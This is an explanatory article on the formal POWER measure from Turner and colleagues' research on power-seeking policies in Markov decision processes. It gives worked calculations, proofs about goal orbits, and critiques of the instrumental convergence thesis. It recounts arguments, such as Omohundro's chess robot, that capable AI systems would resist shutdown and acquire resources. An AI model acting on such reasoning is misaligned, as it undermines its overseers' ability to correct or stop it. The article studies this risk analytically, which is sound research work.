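# Power-seeking policies: defining them by the power of the states they reach

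## Background: states, policies and power as the ability to achieve goals

A power-seeking policy is, roughly, a rule of behaviour that takes an agent to positions from which it could achieve many different goals. The idea comes from research on AI safety, where several writers have argued that a capable machine with almost any aim would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to make the idea exact. It uses a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process (MDP), and measures the power of a state by how well an agent starting there could do, on average, across many possible goals. An action seeks power, compared with another action, if it leads to states with more power.

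### A decision problem as a graph

A Markov decision process consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probabilities of the possible next states. Those probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. A chess position comes close to meeting this condition, while a hand of poker meets it only if the state includes the betting so far.

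Turner and Riggs (2019), in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, use an example with five states:

```
start ───► candy
  │
  └──────► wait ───► chocolate
             │
             └─────► hug
```

From *start* the agent can go to *candy* or *wait*, and from *wait* to *chocolate* or *hug*. *Candy*, *chocolate* and *hug* are terminal states, meaning that an agent that enters one stays there. Each action here has only one possible result. If an action's result depended on chance, its arrow would split into branches, each labelled with a probability.

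A policy, written π, assigns an action to each state. This graph allows four policies because there are two options at *start* and two at *wait*, and a policy must include a choice at *wait* even if it never goes there. Two of them behave identically for an agent that begins at *start*, since both go straight to candy and differ only in the action they assign to *wait*.

A reward function, R, represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to each state. The agent receives that number at every step it spends in the state. Turner and colleagues use this convention, while *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), a tutorial on systems that learn from rewards, assigns a reward to each combination of state and action.

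The discount rate, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 by which each further step of delay multiplies the weight of a reward. With γ at 0.9, a reward one step away counts for nine tenths of its face value, and a reward two steps away for 0.81 of it. The value of a state s under a policy is the total that the agent can expect to collect, with these weights, if it starts in s and follows the policy:

$$V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_0)+\gamma R(s_1)+\gamma^2 R(s_2)+\cdots\right],\qquad s_0=s.$$

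The optimal value of the state is the greatest total that any policy can reach from it, and an optimal policy is one that reaches it:

$$V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)=\max_{\pi}V^{\pi}_R(s,\gamma).$$

Chi and colleagues note that at least one deterministic policy is optimal from every state at once, so "the best the agent could do from here" has a definite meaning in every state. They also note that if all rewards lie between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

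Suppose a goal's scores are 0.6 for candy, 0.9 for chocolate, 0.3 for hug, 0.1 for *wait* and 0 for *start*. With γ at 0.9, going straight to candy is worth 5.4. Waiting and then taking chocolate is worth 7.38 (0.09 for the step spent waiting and 7.29 for everything after it), so the optimal policy waits. If the agent has the same goal but is less patient, with γ at 0.5, going straight to candy is worth 0.60 and waiting for chocolate is worth 0.50, so the optimal policy takes the candy. The optimal policy changes at γ = 0.625.

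Optimal value is always relative to one goal, so it cannot measure power by itself. At γ = 0.9, the goal just described gives *wait* an optimal value of 8.2 and candy 6.0. If we swap the scores of candy and chocolate, *wait* falls to 5.5 and candy rises to 9.0. Someone who wants candy and has it is in an excellent position, but we would hardly call them powerful for that reason.

### Power as a capacity

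Power, according to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, involves the capacity to produce or prevent change. A capacity can exist without anyone using it. Philosophers call such properties dispositions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the usual examples of fragility and solubility. A glass is fragile even while it is unbroken. On the dispositional view of power, as the philosopher Faridun Sattarov describes it in a passage that Turner and Riggs quote, power is a capacity, ability or potential to bring about relevant social, political or moral outcomes. One of his illustrations, according to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews account of his *Power and Technology*, is literacy, a power that people who can read have even when they are asleep.

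*Optimal Farsighted Agents Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), an early draft of the 2021 paper, explicitly adopts this view and describes power as "the ability to achieve goals in general". In its examples, money increases power because it helps with many different projects. Physical restraint reduces power because a person in chains can steer events in fewer directions, and imprisonment does the same to a lesser extent. Death or deactivation removes power entirely.

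The usefulness of money depends on where its owner is. Turner and Riggs note that dollar bills would be of little help to someone living alone near Alpha Centauri. This is a reason to attribute power to the whole state, meaning the agent's possessions together with its surroundings, instead of listing things that confer power. A resource is then anything that puts its holder in a state from which it can achieve many goals.

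The formal version differs in one respect from Sattarov's wording, which refers to *relevant* outcomes, meaning those with some social, political or moral weight. In a Markov decision process, any state can carry a reward, so any difference between states can count as an outcome. A choice between candy and chocolate adds to power just as a choice between war and peace does, unless the modeller selects goals that treat the two choices differently.

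The dispositional view is one of several. Sattarov is a pluralist who sets "power to" alongside the power that one party exercises over another on a given occasion, the power that resides in networks and institutions, and the power that shapes the actors themselves. The journal article *Power to and power over* (2012) disputes the usual separation and argues that "power to" also refers to social relations. If that is right, a model with one agent can capture only part of what the dispositional view is about. The view was still a natural choice for Turner and his co-authors, because the claims they wanted to test concerned what an agent could get done.

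### Where the definition came from

Those claims go back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain common "drives", tendencies that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a talk, makes the case with a chess-playing robot. The robot can't play chess if someone switches it off, so it would rate any action that lets this happen very low, and a capable enough robot would act to prevent it. The same reasoning applies to robots with other goals. It also applies to acquiring space, time, energy and matter, since more of these would help with almost any goal.

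The standard statement of the idea is the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012). According to this thesis, some things are convergently instrumental, meaning that attaining them would raise an agent's chances of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent that places no value on its own survival would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have a reason to survive, because it could then keep working towards what it does value. Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering the subject but finds the word "drive" unhelpful, since it suggests an inner urge. People have no drive to file tax returns, for instance, but they file them to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other aims.

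The 2019 draft by Turner and colleagues gives a more everyday example. Someone who must travel as fast as possible to a random point on the globe will probably start by driving to the nearest airport, because most destinations are too far away to drive to. This conclusion depends on the traveller's situation as well as on the range of destinations. A traveller with a private jet that could take off from the garden would not need to go to the airport.

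For some years these arguments stayed informal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, described them as purely philosophical up to that point and built a mathematical model to support them. Their agent acts in a universe of separate regions and holds a pool of resources, which determines the actions open to it in each region. Extra resources can only add to its options, so they never do harm, and the agent will take whatever it can get unless its goal gives it some specific reason to refrain. The argument is sound, but much of the conclusion is already in the set-up, where the modeller has to say beforehand what the resources are and what they unlock. (The two authors concede that their theorems will look trivial to readers who already found Omohundro convincing.)

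Turner and Riggs dropped that assumption in 2019. Their model contains states, transitions and reward functions, with no separate category of resources, so a position's usefulness has to come from how the states are connected. People also argued publicly about the whole idea that year. The 2019 draft quotes two sceptics, Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, who held that AI never had to evolve and so never developed the survival instinct that leads to an impulse to dominate. A definition based on attainable goals avoids this objection because it does not involve instincts. The draft covered only deterministic processes, and goals that score every state by independent draws from the same distribution. By the 2021 conference paper, Turner and colleagues had extended the theory to stochastic processes and a far wider class of goal distributions.

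Turner has since become more critical of the work, and in May 2023 he added a note to the top of the post calling it "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment". He argued that it gives an unrealistic picture of what reward functions do when people train AI systems. His objection applies to using the theory to predict what trained systems will want, not to using the definition to measure what an agent in a given state could achieve.

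### The definition, and three questions to keep apart

Turner and colleagues define the POWER of a state, written in capitals to distinguish it from the everyday notion, using a collection of goals that each have a probability. For each goal, they take the optimal value of the state, excluding the state's own reward because the agent collects it whatever it does next. They then average these values over the goals, weighted by probability, and rescale the average to give a reward per step instead of a lifetime total. An action seeks power, compared with a named alternative, if the states it leads to have greater expected POWER than the states the alternative leads to. A policy assigns one action to each state and can be judged by those actions.

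The candy graph is large enough to show that three questions are separate: how much power a state gives, whether an action seeks power, and whether most goals call for seeking power. Each goal assigns the scores 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 to candy, chocolate and hug in a different order, and always gives *wait* 0.1 and *start* 0. The six possible goals are equally likely.

The POWER of candy is 0.6, because an agent there can only get candy's score, which averages 0.6 across the goals. The POWER of *wait* is 0.8, because an agent there can choose the better of chocolate and hug, which is worth 0.9 under four of the goals and 0.6 under the other two. These figures are properties of the states and hold whether or not any agent ever visits those states.

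Going from *start* to *wait* therefore seeks power compared with going to candy, at every discount rate between 0 and 1. The comparison is about where the actions lead, not the agent's motives. An agent that cares only about chocolate goes to *wait* because it can reach chocolate from there. Its action is power-seeking even though it has no interest in keeping its options open. Everyday usage is stricter, since calling a politician power-seeking usually implies that the politician wants power.

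Whether waiting is optimal for most goals depends on the discount rate. With γ at 0.9, waiting is optimal for four of the six goals. With γ at 0.5, it is optimal for only two, because an impatient agent gives considerable weight to the unrewarding step it must spend in *wait*. Waiting still counts as power-seeking when γ is 0.5, by the same margin of 0.8 to 0.6, even though candy is better for most of these goals. Turner and colleagues separately define the probability that an action is optimal for a goal drawn at random. The title of their 2021 paper is a claim about this probability, and they prove the claim for processes with certain symmetries. Their definition of a power-seeking action does not depend on this probability.

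## Calculating the power of a state

Turner and colleagues begin by averaging the optimal value of a state over many goals, and they call the result the average optimal value:

$$V^{*}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)\right].$$

Here 𝒟 is the goal distribution, which assigns a probability to each reward function R. The simplest choice is the uniform goal distribution, in which each state's reward is drawn independently, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The worked figures below use this distribution unless otherwise noted, and a different one would change them.

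### Two corrections to the average

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, a critique of the argument that AI systems will seek power, Thorstad (2026) treats average optimal value as a first attempt at defining power. This definition has two faults, which the final formula corrects.

One fault is that the average includes the reward of the state the agent already occupies, which has no bearing on what the agent can bring about. Across the six goals used earlier for the candy graph, candy has an average reward of 0.6 and *wait* always has a reward of 0.1. With γ at 0.5, the average optimal value is 1.2 for candy and 0.9 for *wait*, so an agent with no choices left scores higher than one that can still choose between chocolate and a hug. Subtracting the current state's own reward reverses the order, giving the earlier figures of 0.6 for candy and 0.8 for *wait*.

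The other fault is one of scale. Under the uniform goal distribution, the average optimal value of candy is 5 when γ is 0.9 and 50 when γ is 0.99, and it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Nothing about the agent's situation has changed between these figures except the weight it gives to later steps. A multiplying factor removes the growth, and the result is POWER:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V^{*}_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

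The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the agent's score into a weighted average of the rewards ahead of it. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent goes from *start* to *wait* to chocolate and stays there. Its visit to *start* has a weight of 1, its visit to *wait* has 0.9, and its endless stay in chocolate has 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. These weights add up to 10, as they would for any other policy. Subtracting the reward of *start* leaves a total of 9. Multiplying by the factor, which is 1/9, then gives weights of 0.1 for *wait* and 0.9 for chocolate, which add up to 1. The factor has γ in its denominator because every remaining visit is at least one step away, so its weight includes an extra γ. Multiplying by 1 − γ alone would leave a total of 0.9.

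Turner and colleagues also prove that power can be calculated in an equivalent way, which some readers may find more natural. For each goal, the highest total discounted reward the agent can expect from its next state onwards is multiplied by 1 − γ to get a reward per step. These values are then averaged over the goals.

### The candy graph with uniform goals

An agent in *candy* can only stay there, so the POWER of *candy* is the average of a single draw, 1/2. An agent in *wait* can move to *chocolate* or *hug* and, for each goal, picks whichever has the higher reward, so the POWER of *wait* is the average of the higher of two draws, 2/3. Neither value depends on γ, because in both cases the agent's reward is constant after the current step.

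The best of n such draws averages n/(n + 1). If we make one more draw, each of the n + 1 draws is equally likely to be the highest, so the new one is the highest with probability 1/(n + 1). For any given set of first n draws, the chance that the new draw beats them all is 1 minus the best of them. The best of the first n must therefore average 1 − 1/(n + 1), which equals n/(n + 1).

The gain in POWER from each extra option shrinks quickly. A second option adds 1/6, a third adds 1/12, and a hundredth adds about 0.0001. An agent that can choose among a thousand final states has a POWER of 0.999, and a choice among a million would raise this by only about 0.001. The gain is so small because an agent with a thousand options can already score almost perfectly on nearly every goal in the uniform distribution. The extra options would matter more if goals usually gave most states similar scores and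 a rare few states enormous ones.

The calculation for *start* takes more work, because the agent there has to weigh one final state now against a choice between two others a step later. Going to candy gives it candy's score per step. Waiting gives it

$$y=(1-\gamma)\,R(\text{wait})+\gamma\,\max\{R(\text{chocolate}),R(\text{hug})\},$$

and the agent takes whichever is larger. For any given y, candy scores below y with probability y, and the agent then waits and gets y. Otherwise candy scores somewhere between y and 1, which averages (1 + y)/2. Combining the two cases gives (1 + y²)/2. The average of y² over the three scores inside it is 1/3 + γ²/6, so

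$$\mathrm{POWER}(\text{start},\gamma)=\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma^{2}}{12}.$$

When γ is 0, only the next step counts. The agent can choose between two next states, candy and *wait*, which gives a power of 2/3. As γ approaches 1, the single step in *wait* stops mattering and the agent can choose the best of three final states, which gives a power of 3/4.

| | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
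| Average optimal value of candy | 1.00 | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| Average optimal value of *wait* | 1.17 | 6.5 | 66.5 |
| Average optimal value of *start* | 1.19 | 7.1 | 74.6 |
| POWER of candy | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| POWER of *wait* | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| POWER of *start* | 0.688 | 0.734 | 0.748 |

In his doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proves that counting the states within reach at each step gives an upper limit on POWER when the goals score all states by independent draws from the same distribution. From *start*, the agent could be in either of two states after one step and any of three after two or more. If it could always have the best of these, it would average 2/3 on the next step and 3/4 on every later one, or 2/3 + γ/12 overall. The true figure is lower whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1, because POWER depends on which sequences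 of states the agent can follow. An agent that takes candy loses the chance of chocolate, and a goal that scores *wait* highly may score everything beyond it badly.

All these figures assume that the agent knows its goal before it acts. The goal distribution can therefore represent an agent's credences about its rewards, as Thorstad describes it, only if the agent resolves its uncertainty before it has to choose. If an agent in *wait* had to commit to chocolate or a hug without knowing which it preferred, it would average 1/2, the same as in candy. If the only action in *wait* led to chocolate or a hug on a coin toss, the POWER of *wait* would also be 1/2, even though two different futures would still be possible. The formula also assumes that the agent always finds the best policy, so a less competent agent will generally achieve less than the POWER of its state suggests.

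### How patience can lower POWER

The POWER of *start* rises with γ. In an example from Turner and colleagues, the POWER of one state falls instead. The example compares *off*, A and C in this diagram:

```
off          A ◄───► B          C ◄───► D

The agent can stay put in off, A, C and D, but not in B.
```

*Off* represents shutdown and has no exit, so its POWER is 1/2. An agent in C can stay in C or move to D and stay there. It therefore always gets the larger of two reward draws, so C's POWER is 2/3 at every discount rate.

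An agent in A can stay or move to B, but it cannot settle in B. If its goal scores B above A, the best it can do is go back and forth between them. Whichever course it takes, it will be in A at the second step, the fourth and every other even-numbered step. Its choice affects only the odd-numbered steps, where it gets the better of two draws and averages 2/3. On the even-numbered steps it averages 1/2. The odd-numbered steps carry a share 1/(1 + γ) of the total weight, and the even-numbered ones carry the rest:

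$$\mathrm{POWER}(A,\gamma)=\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{1+\gamma}\cdot\frac{1}{2}.$$

When γ is close to 0, nearly all the weight falls on the next step, where the agent has a choice, so A is about as good as C. As γ rises, the steps without a choice count for more. At γ = 0.9 the POWER of A is 0.588, and as γ approaches 1 it falls to 7/12, or about 0.583. Similarly, someone who may visit a city but must leave the next day is as well off as a resident for that day, but not over a lifetime.

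### Properties that hold in any process

The formula cannot be used directly at γ = 0, where it would divide by zero, or at γ = 1, where optimal values are generally infinite. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER is continuous in γ, and that a change in γ never changes POWER by more than a fixed multiple of that change. POWER therefore has a limit at each end of the range, and they use those limits as its values there. Continuity also means that if one state has strictly more POWER than another for a perfectly patient agent (γ = 1), it has strictly more at every discount rate close enough to 1.

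POWER also has an upper bound, which is the average, over all the goals, of the highest reward available anywhere in the process, since no agent can do better than collect that reward at every step. A state reaches this bound if the agent can go from it to any state in one step, with certainty, and can stay wherever it arrives. The candy graph has five states, so its bound under the uniform distribution is 5/6. The POWER of *start* is below 5/6 even for a perfectly patient agent, because the agent cannot stay in *start* or *wait* when its goal gives one of them the highest reward.

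POWER also has a lower bound, at least when goals assign each state a reward drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. Turner shows that POWER is then never below the average reward of a single state, and that for γ strictly between 0 and 1 it equals that average only if the agent has no choice about its future. Under the uniform goal distribution the lower bound is 1/2, which is the POWER of both candy and *off*.

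Another result of Turner and colleagues concerns neighbouring states. Suppose an agent can move between two states in one step, in either direction and with certainty, and that all rewards lie between b and c. The POWER of the two states then differs by at most

$$(c-b)(1-\gamma).$$

With rewards between 0 and 1, this limit is 0.1 at γ = 0.9 and 0.01 at γ = 0.99. The difference in POWER is limited because an agent in the worse state can move to the better one and then do whatever it could have done from there, so it loses only one step. A and B are such a pair, and at γ = 0.9 their POWER values, 0.588 and 0.579, differ by much less than the limit. For a patient agent, then, a large drop in POWER from one state to the next indicates a move that it cannot quickly undo. Going from *start* to candy is such a move, and at γ = 0.9 it lowers the agent's POWER from 0.734 to 0.5.

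Delay reduces POWER gradually. Turner gives an exact rule for an agent that must pass through a fixed series of states before it reaches a state s. If s is k steps away and the goals are uniform, the agent's present POWER is

$$(1-\gamma^{k})\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}+\gamma^{k}\cdot\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma).$$

An agent ten forced steps away from *wait* has a POWER of 0.558 when γ is 0.9 and 0.651 when γ is 0.99. This increase fits the ordinary view that a short prison sentence takes away most of what a prisoner can do this week but much less of what they can do in their life.

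Exact formulas like the one for *start* are practical only in tiny graphs. For larger processes, Turner shows that POWER can be estimated by drawing goals at random, finding the optimal value for each, and averaging the results. His error bound implies that, with rewards between 0 and 1, about 18,500 random goals are enough to estimate POWER to within 0.01 with 95% probability, regardless of the number of states. The computation needed to solve each goal grows with the number of states and actions, but only polynomially for any fixed γ below 1. The method still requires a complete model of the process, which nobody has for most real situations.

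### Options, survival, resources and luck

In these examples, POWER mostly matches the ordinary idea of power. More options give more POWER, provided the agent can choose among them and keep what it chooses. Remote or temporary options add less.

Under the uniform goal distribution, survival increases an agent's POWER only by giving it choices. An agent that moves through a fixed sequence of different states, with no choices along the way, has a POWER of exactly 1/2, the same as an agent that has been shut down. No state has less POWER than shutdown, and for γ strictly between 0 and 1, every state with a real choice ahead has more.

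The POWER a resource adds also depends, as it should, on what the agent can do with it. In a hypothetical town, an agent with a coin can buy any one of three things and keep it for good, while an agent without a coin can only go home and stay there. The agent's POWER is 3/4 with the coin and 1/2 without it, so the coin adds 1/4. On an island with nothing to buy and only one possible final state, the agent's POWER is 1/2 with or without the coin, so the coin adds nothing.

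Shutdown's POWER of 1/2 is less intuitive, since the 2019 draft by Turner and his co-authors described deactivation as removing power entirely. A randomly drawn goal gives the *off* state a reward of 1/2 on average, and the agent collects that reward at every later step without doing anything. For uniform goals, this only means that the scale starts at 1/2 instead of 0, because any policy that ignores the goal averages 1/2. Any POWER above 1/2 is therefore what the agent gains by taking its goal into account. This gain is 0 for candy, 1/6 for *wait*, and between 1/6 and 1/4 for *start*.

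Subtracting a constant is not enough for other goal distributions. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, argues that a measure of power should reflect an agent's ability to influence outcomes, however good or bad the available outcomes happen to be, and concludes that POWER fails this test. In the candy graph, for example, suppose every goal gives candy 1 more reward than before. An agent stuck in candy can do nothing that it couldn't do previously, yet its POWER rises from 1/2 to 3/2, more than twice that of *wait*. Subtracting the reward of the current state doesn't help, because that removes the reward for the present step only, and the agent keeps collecting it at every later step. Oberman is right about cases like this one, where the goals favour some states over others. How much a state's POWER reflects control rather than good fortune depends on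 which goals are included in the average.

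## Choosing the goals, the discount rate and the list of states

To calculate the POWER of a state, one must first choose a goal distribution, a discount rate and a list of states. Changing any of the three can reverse a comparison between two states. The figures so far have mostly used a uniform distribution over goals, and graphs so small that the list of states is obvious.

### The goals and their scale

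Turner and colleagues point out that POWER is sensitive to the goal distribution. In one of their examples, the distribution contains a single goal, which gives a reward of 1 in the shutdown state and 0 everywhere else. *Off* then has a POWER of 1, the highest possible, because an agent that is off receives the full reward at every step. An agent that has a thousand options but cannot switch itself off has a POWER of 0. With only one goal there is nothing to average over, so POWER is just a rescaled optimal value for that goal.

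A distribution can contain several goals and still have a similar problem, because the goals may differ in scale. Here is a new graph, in which A, B and C are terminal states:

```
x ───► A          y ───► B
                  │
                  └────► C
```

Suppose there are three equally likely goals. One gives a reward of 100 at A, another gives 1 at B, the last gives 1 at C, and each gives nothing anywhere else. The POWER of x is then 100/3 and the POWER of y is 2/3, even though an agent in y can fully achieve two of the three goals and an agent in x only one.

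If the first goal gives a reward of 1 at A instead of 100, the POWER of x falls to 0.33, below that of y. The optimal policies stay the same, because multiplying all of a goal's rewards by the same positive number multiplies every policy's value by that number, which doesn't change their ranking. x has more POWER than y only if the reward at A is above 2, and we can't tell whether it is by observing how agents with these goals behave. Economists have the same difficulty when they try to add up different people's utilities.

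Adding a constant c to every reward in a goal with probability p is harmless by comparison, because it raises the POWER of every state by the same amount, pc.

An obvious remedy is to put all goals on the same range, with the worst state at 0 and the best at 1. In the example, y then leads. But this is only one possible convention, and the choice can change whether x or y leads. Suppose a goal with probability 0.45 gives reward only at A, and a goal with probability 0.55 gives equal reward at B and C. With equal ranges, y leads by 0.55 to 0.45. If we require each goal's rewards to add up to 1, the second goal gives only 0.5 at each of its two states, and x leads by 0.45 to 0.275.

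### Counting the versions of a goal

Turner and colleagues try not to rely on any one distribution over goals. They take a distribution, swap which states get which rewards in every possible way, and count how many of the resulting distributions give one state more POWER than another. The set of these distributions is called the orbit of the original. A single goal also has an orbit, because it can be treated as a distribution that gives that goal a probability of 1.

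Orbits are useful because they are finite. There are infinitely many reward functions, so a claim about "most" of them needs a rule for weighing one infinite collection against another, and the answer could depend on the rule. An orbit of single goals on five states has at most 120 members, because there are 120 ways to rearrange the rewards, so we can count them. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit.

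A goal that pays 1 at A and nothing elsewhere has only five distinct versions, because all that matters is which state gets the 1:

| State with the reward | POWER of x | POWER of y | More POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | x |
| B | 0 | 1 | y |
| C | 0 | 1 | y |
| x | 0 | 0 | tie |
| y | 0 | 0 | tie |

The last two rows are ties because an agent that leaves x or y cannot return, and POWER excludes the reward of the current state. Turner and colleagues compare such a count to a vote. Here y gets two votes, x gets one, and the two ties are abstentions.

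Their definition of "most" requires a result like this in every orbit. For functions of a goal distribution such as POWER, they write

$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)\;\ge_{\text{most}}\;\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s',\gamma)$$

if, for every distribution whose rewards stay within some finite range, at least as many members of its orbit give s strictly more POWER than give s′ strictly more. Ties don't count for either side. The word "most" is therefore a little generous, since an even split satisfies the definition in both directions.

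The count removes the effect of the oversized reward. The distribution with rewards of 100, 1 and 1 has 30 versions, depending on which state gets the 100 and which two get the 1s. Of these, 18 give y more POWER, 8 give x more and 4 are ties. The version we started with, in which the 100 is at A, is one of the 8.

### When one state has more POWER for most distributions

Checking every orbit by hand is impossible, so Turner and colleagues prove Proposition 6.6, which replaces the counting with a test of the graph. The test uses a policy's visit pattern, which records how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted. From x, the only possible pattern is one visit to x followed by A for ever. From y, there are two possible patterns, because the agent visits y once and then stays in either B or C for ever.

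A visit pattern is useful if, for some goal and some discount rate, it is strictly better than every other pattern available from the same state. According to the proposition, if some way of swapping pairs of states turns every useful pattern from s′ into a pattern available from s, then s has at least as much POWER as s′ for most distributions, at every discount rate γ. If s also has a useful pattern that the swap doesn't produce, then whenever γ is strictly between 0 and 1, it is not true that s′ has at least as much POWER as s for most distributions.

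In the example, swapping x with y and A with B turns the only pattern from x into one of the two from y. The other pattern from y, which ends in C, has no match from x. So y has more POWER than x for most distributions, and the reverse is not true.

The proof takes any distribution that gives x more POWER than y and applies the swap to its rewards. An agent in y can now do as well as an agent in x could before, because B has the rewards that A used to have. An agent in x can now do no better than an agent in y could before, because A has the rewards that B used to have. So y now has more POWER than x. Applying the swap again restores the original distribution, so no two distributions become the same one after the swap. Each distribution that favours x is therefore paired with a different one that favours y, so in every orbit at least as many distributions favour y as favour x.

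The test is demanding, and even the candy graph fails it. An agent in candy is already in its final state, while an agent in *wait* first spends one step elsewhere, and no relabelling removes that step. Swapping candy with chocolate and repeating the same argument shows that *wait* still never loses to candy, but the proposition doesn't establish this. Turner and colleagues have a companion result for perfectly patient agents that does cover candy and *wait*, because it compares only where agents can end up.

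The results also hold only for two states at a time. Suppose we add a state z that leads to a choice of D, E or F, and again consider a goal that rewards one state. Two versions of the goal favour y over x and one favours x over y, while three favour z over y and two favour y over z. But the two versions that favour y over x put the reward at B or C, so they also favour y over z. No version ranks z above y and y above x.

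If each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, swapping states leaves the joint reward distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. A result that holds for most distributions in the orbit must hold for that one. So y has at least as much POWER as x whenever rewards are drawn this way, whether from a uniform distribution, a heavily skewed one or any other with a finite range.

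### What the count leaves open

The vote gives every version of a goal the same weight. Turner and colleagues say so themselves, and note that some versions may be likelier than others to turn up in practice, since AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Suppose, in the example with one rewarded state, that designers put the reward at A with probability 0.6 and at each of the other four states with probability 0.1. There are still two versions that favour y and one that favours x, but the POWER of x is now 0.6 and that of y is 0.2. (Turner and colleagues add that it may be hard to specify the versions that avoid bad power-seeking. Thorstad makes unequal likelihood part of a broader objection to predicting behaviour from such counts.)

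A separate difficulty remains even if we treat all states alike. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes two situations whose ranking depends on how rewards are spread, not on which outcomes get them. His example uses decision trees, but it applies directly to POWER if its outcomes are terminal states.

With four outcomes, it works as follows. An agent with a veto can rule out any one outcome, and chance then picks among the other three with equal probability. An agent with a boost can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, while each of the others has a probability of 1/6. Which of them has more POWER depends on the goals:

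| | Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | Uniform goals | One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| POWER with a veto | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| POWER with a boost | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.50 |

In the left column, agents have one bad outcome, and in the right column they have one good outcome. In both columns, each outcome is equally likely to be that one. Tarsney calls the agents on the left "easy to please". They mainly need protection from the bad outcome, so they do better with a veto. The "hard to please" agents on the right do better with a boost, because they want the one good outcome to happen. Under uniform goals, agents do equally well with a veto and a boost.

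Orbits don't settle which situation in this pair has more POWER. Both of the lopsided distributions already treat all outcomes alike, so each is the only member of its orbit, and the situation with more POWER under one has less under the other. Neither situation has more POWER for most distributions, and the comparison has no answer until someone specifies what the goals are like.

Tarsney proves that gaps like this are unavoidable. He assumes only that the distribution over goals treats all outcomes alike, rules out no goal in advance, and almost never produces a goal that is indifferent between all outcomes. Under these assumptions, no complete ranking of situations can guarantee that an agent with a randomly drawn goal is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two situations as the lower-ranked one. He concludes that a notion of power derived purely from first principles will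 either leave some pairs unranked or fail to predict what agents choose. POWER with a fixed distribution ranks every pair, but it requires the information about goals that the orbit method was meant to do without.

### The discount rate

The post that introduced the candy graph has an example of two flatmates who cannot agree on which ice cream shop to visit today or where to move next year. They compromise by letting one choose the shop and the other choose the home. The first gains short-term power, which POWER measures when γ is close to 0, and the second gains long-term power, which it measures when γ is close to 1.

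A small graph shows the reversal exactly. An agent in one state can choose between two terminal states straight away. An agent in another state must first take one forced step, and can then choose among three. Under uniform goals, the agent with the immediate choice has a POWER of 2/3. By the earlier rule for forced steps, the agent that must wait has a POWER of

$$(1-\gamma)\cdot\tfrac12+\gamma\cdot\tfrac34=\tfrac12+\tfrac{\gamma}{4}.$$

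The two choices give equal POWER at γ = 2/3. Below that, the earlier choice between two options gives more, and above it the later choice among three does. At γ = 0.5, the earlier choice gives 0.667 and the later one 0.625. At γ = 0.9, they give 0.667 and 0.725.

Proposition 6.6 cannot apply to these two states. The uniform distribution over goals is the only member of its orbit, so if the graph met the proposition's condition in either direction, one state would have at least as much POWER as the other at every discount rate, which is not the case here. The proposition lets us avoid choosing a discount rate only where the choice does not affect the ranking.

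A value of γ also means little until we know how long a step lasts. Suppose each flatmate chooses between two options under uniform goals, and a step is one day. The choice of ice cream shop affects only the next day, while the choice of home affects every day from the 365th onwards. The shop accounts for a share 1 − γ of the total weight, and the home for a share γ³⁶⁴. With γ at 0.99, these shares are 0.010 and 0.026, so the flatmate who chooses the home gains more POWER. With γ at 0.98, they are 0.020 and 0.0006, so the flatmate who chooses the shop gains about thirty times as much. The two flatmates gain equally when γ is roughly 0.988. Most people would describe both 0.98 and 0.99 as patient, and the two values hardly differ over a single step.

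If we know an agent's preferences, we use the discount rate that is part of them. We have to choose a rate when we compare agents with different degrees of patience, or when we ask about the power of a position that many different agents might occupy.

### What counts as a separate state

Under uniform goals, an agent's POWER grows with the number of final states it can choose among, so it depends on how we divide the world into states. A reader called Ofer raised this objection to Turner's results. He imagined a student who records every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog's contents in the state, no two histories lead to the same state. The graph becomes a tree that branches equally everywhere, and every state has the same POWER. Someone might similarly suggest that a single terminal state is really a million states that look alike to us.

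Turner once accepted this objection, but he rejects it in *MDPs are not subjective*. Engineers decide what information an agent receives and what actions it can output. Those decisions, together with how the environment behaves, determine the states. In Pac-Man, the states might be the possible game screens. The suggestion that being caught by the red ghost is "5 googolplex" different terminal states is a factual claim about what the agent can distinguish, and it is false. Turner accepts that if it were true, optimal policies would tend to run into the ghost.

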